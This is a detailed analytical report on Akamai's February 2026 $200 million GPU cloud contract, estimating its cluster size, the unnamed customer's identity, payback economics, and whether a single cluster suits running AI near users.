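McGowan said in May that Akamai's typical large computing sites have 5 to 10 megawatts and can grow to 20 or 30. A cluster of up to 4,000 GPUs would fit in a 5-megawatt site, even if that power also had to run the cooling. Colocation companies usually count only the power available to the customer's equipment, and by that measure 5,000 GPUs would fit.

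Power therefore does little to narrow down the number of GPUs. A cluster of 2,000 would leave room at the site for other customers. One of 9,000 could fit too, though it would nearly fill a 10-megawatt site unless Akamai expanded the site. Akamai could also limit each GPU to 400 watts, which would cut total power use by about 22 percent. Akamai could therefore run a cluster of several thousand GPUs at one site of ordinary size.

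### The likeliest range

Based on rental prices, the contract probably covers about 2,300 to 3,800 GPUs, and equipment costs make 5,000 or more hard to justify. Allowing some room for error, the range is 2,000 to 4,000. If 80 percent of the money goes to GPUs, the price is between $1.14 and $2.28 per GPU per hour. For 3,000 GPUs, it would be $1.52, or $1.90 if the whole $200 million went to GPUs.

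Several facts could move the estimate:

- **The GPUs' share of the spending.** At $1.52 an hour, a share of 95 percent would pay for about 3,560 GPUs and a share of 70 percent for about 2,630.
- **The start of the term.** If the four years began at signing, the same price would pay for about 3,500 GPUs, because the customer would use them for fewer hours.
- **Spending above the minimum.** If Akamai sized the cluster for $250 million of spending, the same price and share would give 3,750 GPUs.
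- **The price Akamai paid for its hardware.** At $28,500 per GPU, a cluster of 5,000 would leave only $3,500 per GPU over four years for everything else, while at $15,000 it would leave $17,000 and look much more plausible.

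## Who is the customer, and why did it choose Akamai?

The customer is still unnamed and appears to have said nothing in public about the contract. Almost all the information about the customer comes from Akamai, mainly from answers Leighton and McGowan gave to analysts. Those answers rule out OpenAI and make several other companies unlikely, but they don't point to any one company.

### What Akamai has said about it

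In its March release, Akamai described the customer as a "major U.S. tech company at the forefront of the AI revolution". Leighton described it as a "pivotal player" in AI on the February call. Those phrases could fit a model developer, a chip company or a large software business that has built AI into its products.

When an analyst asked whether the customer already used CIS, McGowan said it was an existing customer for CDN and security services, though not one of Akamai's largest. He added that the two sides had been discussing "a pretty exciting workload" for several months. They signed outside the normal renewal cycle, so the customer's AI project probably prompted the contract.

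The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years* counts this company among customers "that Akamai did not have two years ago", which seems to differ from McGowan's account. Both could be true, because McGowan did not say when the company first became a customer, but the article gives no source for its claim.

### Which companies can be ruled out?

Akamai has described the customers in four large cloud contracts that it signed between early 2025 and August 2026.

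| Contract | Akamai's description of the customer | Earlier dealings with Akamai | Name reported in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, $100 million | One of the world's largest technology companies | Ran media applications on Akamai's cloud | None |
| February 2026, $200 million | Major US technology company at the forefront of AI | Bought CDN and security services | None |
| May 2026, $1.8 billion | Leading US developer of frontier models (the most capable AI models) | Unclear; McGowan spoke of a "new customer win" | Anthropic |
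| August 2026, $600 million | US technology company working on robotics | None; a new customer | None |

**OpenAI** is the only company that Akamai has ruled out by name. On the May call, an analyst asked whether the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would affect Akamai's business. Leighton answered that OpenAI "is not and has not been a customer" of Akamai, although the two companies work together on security vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not sign the $200 million contract, because Leighton said it about three months after announcing the deal and his wording covers every Akamai service.

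**Anthropic** is probably not the customer either, because it was reportedly the customer for the May contract, and the February and May customers are almost certainly different companies. Leighton introduced the May contract as following one with a company "also at the forefront of the AI revolution", and then referred to the two customers as "these leaders in AI". McGowan's phrase "new customer win" is weaker evidence, because it could also mean a new contract with an existing customer. Akamai (2026) called the May customer only a frontier model provider, and Bloomberg, as reported by The Next Web, identified it as Anthropic. If Bloomberg was wrong, most of the case against Anthropic disappears. Riley names Anthropic as the customer for the September contract, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a company can agree to publicity for one contract and keep another confidential.

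**The robotics company** that signed in August is a different customer. Akamai (2026) called it "also a new customer" in its second-quarter results, whereas the February customer already bought CDN and security services. The evidence is strong, but it doesn't rule out any particular company, because the robotics company is also unnamed.

**The $100 million customer of 2025** is very likely also a different company. According to Data Center Dynamics, it already made substantial use of Akamai's cloud for media applications, and Akamai was building a data center in Scandinavia to serve it across Europe. When an analyst asked what the February customer had been buying, and specifically raised cloud infrastructure services (CIS), McGowan mentioned only CDN and security. He also discussed the two contracts separately on the same call. His remark on that call that "It's not the same customer" doesn't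 settle the question, because he was comparing the 2025 customer with a social networking platform that had recently moved more of its computing to Akamai.

**The three big US hyperscalers** look unlikely, though the evidence is weaker. Leighton said in February that all three already used Akamai's computing services and that two were large delivery and security customers. McGowan described the customer as a middling buyer of CDN and security services, which doesn't fit any of the three well. But he never said it bought only those services, and a "large" customer need not be one of the largest.

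These exclusions still leave many American technology companies as possible customers. Fierce Network's *Akamai inks $200M GPU deal with major tech co* did not name the customer, and neither did The Next Web in May. No credible report seems to have named it since.

### What will the customer use the cluster for?

On the February call, Leighton described the customer's project as a big and critical AI application, but he did not say what it does.

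Two remarks suggest that at least part of the cluster will run a product for the public or for other businesses. In the March release, Adam Karon, Akamai's chief operating officer, said the cluster would deliver the performance that the customer's "end-users expect". Chatbot users notice a slow reply but would rarely notice a slow training run. McGowan also said that the customer would do its own testing before "a full launch". Neither remark is conclusive. "Full launch" may mean only that the whole cluster is in use, and in the same statement Karon presented the contract as support for Akamai's plan to serve "the entire AI lifecycle", which would include training.

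Akamai's longer lists of uses are about its GPU business in general. In February, an analyst asked how broad the demand for Akamai Inference Cloud was. Leighton said that the large customer had already committed to a substantial part of the new capacity, then went straight to the "areas of interest". He mentioned converting video between formats, live translation, generating images and video, interpreting camera images, changing game characters during play, and controlling robots and self-driving cars. In context, these were the interests of all Akamai's prospective customers, though the list is easy to misread as the large customer's uses. Later in the call, he added spoken conversation with an avatar, again as a general example.

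Akamai (2026) listed post-training among the uses of its new Blackwell GPUs on March 3, but it was describing a purchase for its whole GPU platform, so the customer may want its share for post-training, inference or both at different times of day. A company with many users in North America could answer their questions during the day and fine-tune its models at night, when fewer people are online.

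Training a very large model from scratch is the least likely use. In Akamai's *阿卡邁科技 (AKAM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the August call in English and Chinese, Leighton said that Akamai was not in the business of training "the giant models", although medium and smaller ones worked well on its platform. The choice of a GPU without NVLink is consistent with his statement. Akamai said in another release that the cluster is "at the metro edge", which normally means in or near a large city. Such a site would suit a service with many users nearby, but post-training could run there too.

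### Akamai's explanation

Akamai says it won the contract on performance, cost and trust. Leighton gave these reasons in February when an analyst asked why this customer had chosen Akamai over its competitors. He emphasized trust, saying that reliability and customer support matter more when an application is critical. In May, he said that the February and May customers had both chosen Akamai for scale, performance and reliability, but did not mention cost.

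Trust is the most plausible of these reasons, because the customer had already worked with Akamai. A business that uses Akamai's CDN and security services knows how often the servers fail and how quickly support staff respond. It would also already have contracts and technical contacts with the company. Leighton said that one of Akamai's competitors had several outages lasting hours during the recent holiday season, and a company planning an important AI service might well have noticed. But the robotics company committed three times as much in August with no such history, so earlier experience of Akamai can't be essential.

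The evidence that cost drove the choice is mixed. Akamai's list price is lower than the hyperscalers' prices but not lower than every neocloud's. Leighton's examples of savings were mostly comparisons with hyperscalers. An Indian chatbot company, for instance, paid 45 percent less for computing than it would have paid a hyperscaler. If the February customer was comparing Akamai with neoclouds, it may have saved little or even paid more.

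Akamai may have a clearer price advantage in egress, the data that leaves a cloud for users or other networks. Many cloud companies charge for egress by the gigabyte, and Leighton said in August that it costs Akamai much less than it costs competitors because of Akamai's delivery network. This matters more for applications that send out a lot of data. A service that sends out a million 50-megabyte video clips a day has 50,000 gigabytes of egress. A chatbot that sends a million 2-kilobyte replies a day has only 2 gigabytes, so the cost of egress would hardly affect its operator's choice of provider.

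Performance is the hardest reason to assess. Leighton said that the hyperscalers rent computing from Akamai because it can run their software in many more places, closer to their users. That advantage is much smaller for a cluster in one data center, although it may apply to the other cloud services in the contract. Akamai has not published any test comparing the cluster with a competitor's.

### The explanation from scarcity

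McGowan gave a different reason for contracts of this kind in May, when he was asked why Akamai was selling so much dedicated capacity. He said many customers wanted it "because there is scarcity in the marketplace".

The GPU shortage became clearer over the year. In August, McGowan said that all of Akamai's GPU capacity was sold out and that many customers were "essentially preordering" it months ahead. Some asked for any spare GPUs and agreed that Akamai could take them back with some notice. He also said that prices were changing quickly and that Akamai charged more for repeat orders when its own costs had risen. A customer that waited six months therefore risked paying more or not getting GPUs at all.

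Anthropic's purchases show how a shortage can shape an AI company's choice of supplier. By May, it was using chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA and had taken all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The Next Web concluded that Anthropic was buying computing from every available provider. A company in that position can choose Akamai without thinking it is better than its rivals, as long as Akamai is good enough and able to deliver.

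A shortage of GPUs is a good explanation for why the customer committed to four years in the February contract and signed at least seven months before the first revenue was due. It may have doubted that it could rent several thousand GPUs when it needed them. The shortage explains less about why it chose Akamai, which had no spare cluster and still had to order the GPUs. A customer that needed GPUs immediately would have had to go elsewhere, unless the wait was just as long everywhere.

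The shortage of GPUs and data center space may have made Akamai's strengths matter more. Leighton said in May that customers chose Akamai partly for its ability to find data center space around the world. In August, McGowan said Akamai could often go a couple of hundred miles to a state with cheaper electricity and connect the site to its own network. He also said Akamai's investment-grade credit rating helped it deal with colocation companies. Few customers care how a provider finds GPUs and space when both are easy to get, but in early 2026 a credible promise to deliver by the fourth quarter could have been worth more than a slightly lower price.

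The customer most likely chose Akamai both because it wanted to secure GPUs in a tight market and because it already knew Akamai and trusted it to deliver them. How much each reason mattered is unknown. Leighton was speaking about this customer, but he was also promoting Akamai to investors, and McGowan was speaking about customers in general. Leighton said in May that every such deal is competitive, so other companies probably bid for this one. Their bids would be the best evidence of why the customer chose Akamai, particularly if one of them was cheaper or promised the GPUs sooner.

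## What does the contract cost Akamai, and when does it pay?

Akamai has not published a budget for this contract. In February it said it would spend about $250 million to expand Akamai Inference Cloud, and this customer will use only part of the new capacity. If the cluster has 3,000 GPUs and its equipment costs $60 million, Akamai would recover that money about 19 months after service begins. The contract had probably started to bring in revenue by November 2026, but Akamai hasn't confirmed this.

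### From order to revenue

Akamai has to spend most of the money, on equipment and space, before it earns any. According to Barchart's *Our Top 5 Analyst Questions From Akamai's Q2 Earnings Call*, McGowan said in August that large contracts typically take six to nine months to produce revenue.

| Period in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| January to March | Akamai announced the contract and was ordering GPUs. The company's capital expenditure was $206 million, about $50 million below forecast, partly because some spending moved to the next quarter. |
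| April to June | Akamai began to take delivery of the GPUs. It forecast capital expenditure of $433 million to $453 million for the quarter. |
| October to December | Akamai expected the first revenue from the contract. |

The spending figures cover the whole company, and from May they also include equipment for the $1.8 billion contract.

Akamai's third-quarter call on November 5 left some doubt about whether the customer had started. *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Lincoln, 2026) reports that two of Akamai's "first three large CIS deals" were producing revenue and that Leighton expected the third to start later in the quarter. It doesn't list the three, but they are probably the contracts of February, May and August, because Akamai had been adding up its large commitments for the year, which it put at more than $2.8 billion on the August call (Akamai, 2026).

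If so, the $200 million contract is probably one of the two that had started, since Akamai signed it at least two months before the May contract and had GPUs arriving in the spring. But it could be the third, which had not started. The list might also include the $100 million contract of 2025, which was already producing revenue, and in that case only one of the February and May contracts had started by November 5.

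McGowan also said on the November call that supply chain problems and late data centers would move about $30 million of revenue on two contracts from the fourth quarter into 2027. The February contract can account for less than half of that, because its revenue averages $12.5 million a quarter.

### The spending plan for 2026

In February, Akamai forecast capital expenditure of 23 to 26 percent of revenue for 2026. That implies about $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $820 million, or 19 percent of revenue, in 2025.

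| Part of the plan | Share of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, including GPUs | 10 to 13% | $440 million to $590 million |
| Delivery and security | 4% | $180 million |
| Software that Akamai develops for its own use | 8% | $360 million |
| Office IT and facilities | The remainder | Not given |

The $250 million for Akamai Inference Cloud falls under computing. Leighton said it would increase the service's capacity about tenfold compared with the GPUs Akamai had placed in 20 cities the previous autumn. Akamai planned to rent out the GPUs this customer did not take, by the hour or as other clusters.

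Another $200 million or so would cover higher hardware prices and add no capacity. AI companies were ordering so much hardware that memory chips had become scarce and expensive, which raised the price of servers. McGowan said that without this increase, capital expenditure would have been 18 to 22 percent of revenue. Most of the extra cost falls on computing, because those servers contain the most memory, but Akamai did not say how much comes from the GPU servers. McGowan said the company was looking for other suppliers to limit the increase, and in the first quarter some components cost less than Akamai had expected.

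Akamai could afford the February plan without new borrowing. It ended 2025 with $1.9 billion in cash and securities, and its operations produced $1.5 billion in cash that year. In May 2026, after signing the larger contract, it borrowed $3.5 billion by issuing convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares or their value in cash, according to its second-quarter report (Akamai, 2026). The notes pay no interest, but Akamai spent a net $237 million on related transactions that limit the dilution of existing shares. Part of the proceeds will pay for cloud equipment, but Akamai had ordered the GPUs for the February contract months earlier.

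### The effect on profit

When Akamai buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's useful life, which is the number of years it expects to use the machine. The amount it subtracts from profit each year is called depreciation. For example, if a GPU and its share of the server cost $20,000 and have a useful life of five years, depreciation is $4,000 a year. But Akamai pays the full $20,000 at the start, and it also has to pay for data center space while it is still installing the equipment.

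Akamai therefore forecast an adjusted operating margin of 26 to 28 percent for 2026, down from 30 percent in 2025. This margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, not counting stock-based pay and certain other items. McGowan attributed the decline mainly to colocation and depreciation as Akamai built up CIS. At Akamai's forecast revenue, each percentage point is worth about $45 million, so the decline represents roughly $90 million to $180 million of profit.

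Akamai's share price fell after the February results, mainly because of the profit forecast and the higher costs. The company expected revenue to grow 5 to 8 percent in 2026, but it expected adjusted earnings of $6.20 to $7.20 per share. The middle of that range is 6 percent below the $7.12 it earned in 2025. The new contract could do little to help in 2026, because even a full fourth quarter of service would add only about $12.5 million, or 0.3 percent of forecast revenue, and the costs would start months earlier.

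The margin was 25 percent in the third quarter, slightly lower than the February forecast. According to Lincoln, McGowan thought it might fall by about another percentage point in the first half of 2027 before recovering. By then most of the pressure came from larger contracts. The November forecast for 2026 earnings, $6.47 to $6.68 per share, was still within the original range.

### A dollar of revenue for a dollar of equipment

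The rule of thumb that a dollar of capital expenditure brings in about a dollar of revenue almost certainly refers to revenue per year. Neither McGowan nor the analyst who raised it in February said so, but a company that earned only one dollar in total from each dollar of equipment would have nothing left to pay for space, electricity or staff.

If the rule means that each dollar of equipment brings in a dollar of revenue a year, the February contract's $50 million a year requires about $50 million of equipment, a fifth of the planned $250 million. If it means a dollar over the whole contract, Akamai would need $200 million of equipment to earn $200 million, leaving nothing to cover its other costs.

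McGowan said the rule "would not hold true" for this purchase, mainly because of the price of memory, but that it was "not that far off". Akamai's discounts for large commitments also lower the return. McGowan gave no figures for either effect, but a hypothetical server that costs $100,000 and earns $100,000 a year shows how they combine. If memory prices add $15,000 to the cost and the customer gets 10 percent off, the server earns $90,000 a year on $115,000, or 78 cents a year per dollar spent.

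A large contract can depart much further from the rule. By the figures Akamai gave in May, the $1.8 billion contract brings in only about 32 cents a year per dollar of equipment, but it runs for seven years. At that rate, the equipment for the four-year, $200 million February contract would cost almost $160 million, leaving little more than $40 million for all other costs. Akamai is very unlikely to have agreed to that, so the February contract probably earns considerably more per dollar of equipment each year.

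### A worked example

The example below estimates when Akamai would recover its money. Only the revenue comes from Akamai's figures, and the rest are assumptions:

- **Revenue:** $50 million a year for four years, all of it from the cluster.
- **Equipment:** 3,000 GPUs with their servers, network and storage, at a total cost of $45 million, $60 million or $90 million. That is $15,000, $20,000 or $30,000 per GPU.
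- **Colocation:** $200 a month for each kilowatt of computing equipment. The cluster needs 2,700 kilowatts, so this comes to $6.5 million a year.
- **Electricity:** 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. With cooling, the cluster draws about 3,500 kilowatts around the clock, which costs $2.5 million a year.
- **Staff, bandwidth and repairs:** $3.5 million a year.

The example ignores tax, interest and Akamai's general overheads. Running costs total $12.5 million a year, a quarter of the contract's revenue. Akamai expects about the same share across all the large contracts it signed in 2026, so the total is reasonable even if the individual items are wrong.

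The time needed to recover the equipment cost is:

years to recover the cost = equipment cost ÷ (yearly revenue − yearly running costs)

Yearly revenue of $50 million minus $12.5 million in cash costs leaves $37.5 million, so Akamai would recover the cost of $60 million of equipment in 1.6 years. Yearly profit is that $37.5 million minus depreciation, so it depends on the equipment's useful life.

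| Equipment cost | Years to recover it | Cash left after four years | Yearly profit, four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million | 1.2 | $105 million | $26.3 million | $28.5 million | $30.0 million |
| $60 million | 1.6 | $90 million | $22.5 million | $25.5 million | $27.5 million |
| $90 million | 2.4 | $60 million | $15.0 million | $19.5 million | $22.5 million |

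If service began on November 1, 2026, Akamai would recover its equipment costs in January 2028, June 2028 or March 2029. Three months of colocation fees before the start would delay recovery by only about two weeks. But Akamai probably paid for the GPUs several months before the start of service, so its money is tied up for longer than the table shows.

A longer useful life raises the yearly profit but doesn't by itself make the contract more valuable. With a six-year life for the $60 million cluster, Akamai would report a profit of $27.5 million a year, or $110 million over the term. If nobody wanted the GPUs afterwards, it would have to write off the remaining $20 million of their cost, which would reduce the total to $90 million, the same as with a four-year life. The longer life is justified only if the GPUs keep earning money in years five and six.

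The results are more sensitive to the cluster's share of the revenue. If the cluster accounts for 80 percent of the contract, it earns $40 million a year. The recovery times then rise to 1.6, 2.2 and 3.3 years, and yearly profit on the $60 million cluster with a four-year life falls from $22.5 million to $12.5 million. The customer's other cloud services would bring in the remaining $10 million, but Akamai would also have to pay to provide them.

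### What if the GPUs lose their value?

The minimum commitment protects Akamai for the first four years, unless the customer goes bankrupt or has a right to leave early. If the contract in the example ended after two years, Akamai would have collected $75 million after running costs, enough to pay for the equipment in the two cheaper cases. In the $90 million case, it would be $15 million short and would have to find another customer for the GPUs.

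After year four, Akamai bears the whole risk, but the rent could fall a long way before the GPUs stopped being worth running. In the example, the customer pays $1.90 per GPU-hour. Running costs are 48 cents per GPU-hour if the cluster is always busy, or 79 cents if it is busy 60 percent of the time. At a rent of $1.00 and 80 percent use, the old cluster would earn about $8.5 million a year after running costs.

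Even so, Akamai might do better to replace the cluster. It takes up 2,700 kilowatts of data center capacity, and newer GPUs could produce more with the same power. If data center space is still as scarce in 2030 as it was in 2026, the old GPUs could be profitable and still not be the best use of the site. Old hardware also tends to need more repairs.

So far the GPUs have gained value, because the memory shortage has pushed up the price of new cards. That's weak evidence about their value in 2030, since new cards could get cheaper if the memory supply recovers, and rents for old ones could then fall too.

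When an analyst asked in May how Akamai would pay for its expansion, McGowan said these projects have "phenomenal free cash flow after the initial deployment". In the example, that holds for the four years of the contract, because three-quarters of the revenue is left as cash once Akamai has bought the equipment. He didn't say what the GPUs might earn afterwards.

### What if delivery is late?

If the customer still pays for the full four years, a three-month delay in the example would postpone $12.5 million of Akamai's revenue rather than eliminate it, and add about $1.6 million in colocation fees. Akamai would lose more if the contract has a fixed end date or lets the customer claim compensation.

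On the November call, McGowan said that the delays to the two contracts would not reduce their total revenue or lead to penalties, and that Akamai had resolved the problems. Leighton compared the delays to the small jobs left at the end of a construction project and said that the 2027 forecast allowed for more delays. Those answers are reassuring about the two contracts, but the February contract may not be one of them, and its terms could be different.

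Late deliveries do more harm to Akamai's yearly forecasts. In May the company raised its forecast for CIS growth in 2026 to at least 50 percent. CIS grew 40 percent in the first quarter and 34 percent in the third, so the forecast depended heavily on large contracts starting on time in the fourth.

Margins are also lower while the equipment is idle. Barchart reports that McGowan said colocation and hardware costs reduce margins at first, but a large contract usually reaches full profitability within a quarter of deployment. A contract that started in November 2026 would therefore reach it in early 2027.

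### Are reserved GPUs less profitable?

Akamai expects a lower margin on its largest reserved contracts than on GPUs it rents by the hour. McGowan said in May that depreciation is the largest cost of the reserved contracts.

The example suggests how much revenue Akamai might be giving up. If it rented the same 3,000 GPUs by the hour at the list price of $2.50, it would earn $50 million a year if customers used them 76 percent of the time, and $59 million at 90 percent. Akamai had sold all its GPU capacity by August 2026, so hourly rental might well have brought in more that year. But Akamai couldn't count on use staying that high until 2030.

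When an analyst raised this in May, Leighton replied that Akamai sells GPUs both ways and finds both attractive. McGowan added that Akamai would focus on growth rather than on raising its margins for the next year or two.

Lincoln reports that in November, Akamai said it expected the contracts it had signed that year to have a combined operating margin of about 30 percent once they are all running fully, at the end of 2028. That would match Akamai's overall margin in 2025 and exceed its 25 percent margin in the third quarter of 2026. Akamai also expects an after-tax return of about 13 percent a year on the money it invests in the contracts.

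These averages may not apply to the February contract, because Anthropic's contract makes up about four-fifths of the total value and is for CPUs. McGowan said that many of the other large deals Akamai was discussing offered significantly higher returns because they were smaller or shorter than Anthropic's. The February contract is both smaller and shorter, so it may also do better than the average, although McGowan was talking about deals that Akamai had not yet signed.

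At a 30 percent margin, the February contract would earn an operating profit of $15 million a year, or $60 million over the term. The example's most expensive cluster would have that margin if its useful life were four years. The cluster that costs $60 million would have a 45 percent margin over the same life, but that may be too optimistic, partly because the example leaves out Akamai's general overheads.

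## Does one large cluster fit the case for running AI near its users?

Akamai promotes its GPU service mainly on location. When Akamai launched its Inference Cloud in October 2025, Leighton said the next wave of AI needed "the same proximity to users" that had let the internet grow, and Akamai (2025) promised AI decision-making in thousands of places. Four months later, Akamai announced a contract for several thousand GPUs. It wrote in March that the cluster was in "a data center", and one building can't be close to all the users of a major technology company.

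The industry calls servers near users the edge and large central sites the core, and Akamai has described this cluster as both. In a March 16 release, Akamai (2026) listed its multi-thousand-GPU clusters under "Production-Grade AI at the Core" but also placed the $200 million cluster "at the metro edge". A data center outside Chicago could fit both descriptions, since it would be close to users in Chicago but far from users in Miami. For most uses of a language model, users in Miami would hardly notice the extra delay.

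### Where Akamai can run AI

Akamai's network has several layers, and the more capable layers have fewer sites. Leighton gave most of the counts below on Akamai's May call.

| What can run there | Number of places |
|---|---|
| Small functions, such as choosing which version of a page to show | About 4,300 locations in 700 cities |
| Containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) | Well over 100 cities |
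| Full cloud services, including virtual servers | Several dozen cities |
| Models on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | A couple of dozen cities |
| The $200 million cluster | One data center |

Akamai has added GPU locations slowly. It launched the service in 17 locations, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, and had about 20 by February 2026. Even in May, only about one in 30 of Akamai's 700 cities had the new GPUs, so the figure of 4,300 locations is a poor guide to how close a user is to one of those GPUs.

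Akamai's plan for connecting the layers follows AI Grid, an NVIDIA reference design (a blueprint for other companies) for running many GPU sites as one service. Software that Akamai calls an orchestrator decides where to send each request. If a shopper in Lisbon asks a store's chatbot about returns, a server there could first check whether someone recently asked the same thing in other words and, if so, reuse that answer, a technique called semantic caching. Otherwise, the orchestrator could send the question to a small model on the nearest GPUs, perhaps in Madrid. It would send requests that need long reasoning to a large central cluster.

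Some of this was still a plan in the spring of 2026. Leighton described it in May as "the goal", and the March release used the future tense for semantic caching at the edge.

Akamai's design includes big clusters. Karon said in the March release that central sites would continue to offer the best "tokenomics", or cost and output per token, for training and for frontier models. On Akamai's August call, Leighton cited a post by the company's chief technology officer that described a "flexible continuum" from core to edge. The $200 million cluster fits that strategy, but so would a sale at almost any site, so Akamai's GPU sales don't show that users need GPUs nearby.

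### How much does distance slow a reply?

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and a request has to reach the server before the reply can come back. The minimum delay is therefore:

added milliseconds per round trip = 2 × distance in kilometers ÷ 200

A server 2,000 kilometers away adds at least 20 milliseconds of delay. Real delays are longer because cables don't run straight and equipment along the route adds time. *DeServe* (2025), a paper on running language models on scattered GPUs, gives a delay of around 60 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States, compared with a minimum of 40 for a distance of 4,000 kilometers each way. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports network delays to popular AI services of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location.

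The table compares the minimum delay over 2,000 kilometers with the time the work itself takes. The first two rows use Akamai's own 8-bit test of one GPU with 100 requests at once. The working times in the other rows are assumptions.

| Task | Time for the work itself | Added by distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a 500-token answer | 22 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.1% |
| Producing the first token of that answer | 0.10 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 20% |
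| Starting a spoken reply | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 7% |
| Agent making 20 calls of 2 seconds each | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1% |
| Agent making 20 calls of 0.05 seconds each | 1 second | 0.4 seconds | 40% |
| Game character reacting to a player | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 67% |

Distance hardly matters for long written answers. The server sends each token as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the user's computer to confirm the last one, so the whole stream arrives slightly later. In the example, the first token arrives after 0.12 seconds instead of 0.10, a 20 percent increase that few people could notice.

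Speech allows less delay, because people in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. On Akamai's February call, Leighton said that someone talking with an avatar can't rely on a data center far away, or "it's not the same experience". He is right about very long distances. A user in Sydney whose avatar runs in Virginia would wait at least 150 milliseconds for the network alone, which is most of the normal pause. But at 2,000 kilometers, the network takes up only a tenth of that pause. A voice service therefore needs a data center on the right continent much more than one in the right city.

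Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, can multiply the delay. Akamai argued at the launch that if each of several calls to a model crosses a slow network, the whole task feels sluggish. The two agent rows in the table show that the effect depends on how long each call takes. An agent that writes a page of code at every step loses 1 percent, while one that makes quick checks on a card payment could lose much more.

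The developer can also avoid much of this delay by running the agent's program in the same data center as the model. The 20 calls then stay inside the building, and only the user's first request and the final result travel 2,000 kilometers. This doesn't help if the agent has to query a database elsewhere at every step. In that case, it may be best to put the model near the data, which could be far from the user.

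The case for running AI near its users is strongest for tasks with very short time limits. Akamai says game studios are using its service to control characters in under 50 milliseconds. If the model takes 30 of those milliseconds, the round trip to a site 2,000 kilometers away would use up the other 20, even over a perfectly straight cable. McGowan said in February that some customers found even a neighboring state too far and needed servers within a couple of hundred miles.

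A single cluster can't meet that requirement for a whole country. A circle with a radius of 200 miles covers about 326,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take around 30 overlapping circles. Akamai would need fewer if it served only the largest cities. For a national chatbot, though, one well-placed site may be enough. A cluster near Dallas would be within about 3,000 kilometers of nearly everyone in the contiguous states, so the minimum delay would be 30 milliseconds or less.

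Akamai's existing network can also shorten the wait without any GPUs nearby. Opening a new secure connection typically takes two round trips before the request can go out, so a user 2,000 kilometers from the cluster waits at least 60 milliseconds in all. If a CDN server 50 kilometers away handles the opening steps and keeps a connection to the cluster ready, the total falls to about 21 milliseconds. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* notes that CDNs can reduce the delay but can't remove the rest of it while the model stays remote. The customer in this contract already used Akamai's CDN, so it could get this benefit with all its GPUs in one building.

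### Would a million videos overload one site?

Leighton's other argument is about bandwidth. In February he said that a core data center doesn't have the capacity to generate or process "millions of personalized videos concurrently".

A high-definition stream needs about 5 megabits per second, so a million streams need 5,000 gigabits per second. That would require 13 network links of 400 gigabits per second each. If Akamai divided the work among 20 cities, each city would send 250 gigabits per second, which one link could carry.

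Leighton compared personalized video to live sports, but it is harder to deliver from one place. When a million people watch the same match, the broadcaster can send one copy to each of Akamai's 700 cities, for a total of 3.5 gigabits per second, and local servers repeat it for every viewer. With personalized video, each viewer needs a different stream, so all million streams have to travel the whole distance from the GPUs.

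However, a cluster of this size would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of bandwidth. If each GPU could generate ten video streams in real time, which is a generous assumption, a cluster of 3,000 would produce 30,000 streams. They would total 150 gigabits per second, less than half the capacity of one link. A million streams would need 100,000 GPUs and about 117 megawatts of power, at the 1,170 watts per GPU estimated earlier. Akamai would have to spread those GPUs over a dozen 10-megawatt sites whatever the state of the network.

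Bandwidth matters sooner when each stream needs little computing. If a GPU could convert 100 live streams from one format to another, 3,000 GPUs would send out 1,500 gigabits per second. Camera video raises the same problem in the other direction. A retailer with 10,000 cameras at 4 megabits per second each has to move 40 gigabits per second to wherever the model runs. Processing the video in each region avoids most of that long-distance traffic.

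Text needs almost no bandwidth. A million people receiving 23 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, use less than 1 gigabit per second in total. Even if formatting multiplied that by ten, the traffic would still fit easily on one link. Leighton's bandwidth argument doesn't apply if the customer is running a chatbot.

### The price of spreading GPUs out

Spreading GPUs across many cities can leave them underused because each site has fewer requests to batch. In Akamai's test, a single GPU handled 100 requests at once with little loss of speed.

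Suppose a company's chatbot has 100 requests in progress worldwide at any moment. One central GPU could handle them all for about $1,825 a month at Akamai's list price. Running the model in 20 cities would take at least 20 GPUs, each handling five requests, and would cost at least $36,500 a month. Each user's text might appear up to 17 percent faster because fewer people would share each GPU, but the company could get some of that improvement by adding a second or third GPU at the central site.

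The penalty shrinks as demand grows. If the chatbot had 100 requests in progress in every city, it would need about 20 GPUs whether they were in one place or spread across the cities. The paper *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) represents a busy server with the smallest batch that reaches 95 percent of the output possible with the largest batch that fits in memory. Beyond that batch size, pooling more users in one place adds almost nothing to each GPU's output. Scattered GPUs are therefore reasonable for a popular model, or for a small model that many customers share, but expensive for a company's own rarely used model.

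Robots may be a partial exception. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured three models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With a single request, the part that plans the movements used 4.6 to 18.7 percent of the GPU's peak computing throughput, and batching requests raised that share. But the part that interprets the images and instructions already kept the GPU busy, so batching helped it little. A GPU serving a few robots in one city would therefore waste less of its capacity than the chatbot example suggests.

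Demand also moves around the world with the time of day. If Europe needs 1,000 GPUs in its afternoon and 200 at night, and East Asia needs the reverse, two separate sites need 2,000 GPUs, while one shared pool would need 1,200. In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this effect using records of real chatbot conversations from five regions. Within a single region, the load varied over the day by a factor of 2.88 to 32.64. The combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29, and buying enough GPUs for the combined peak cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

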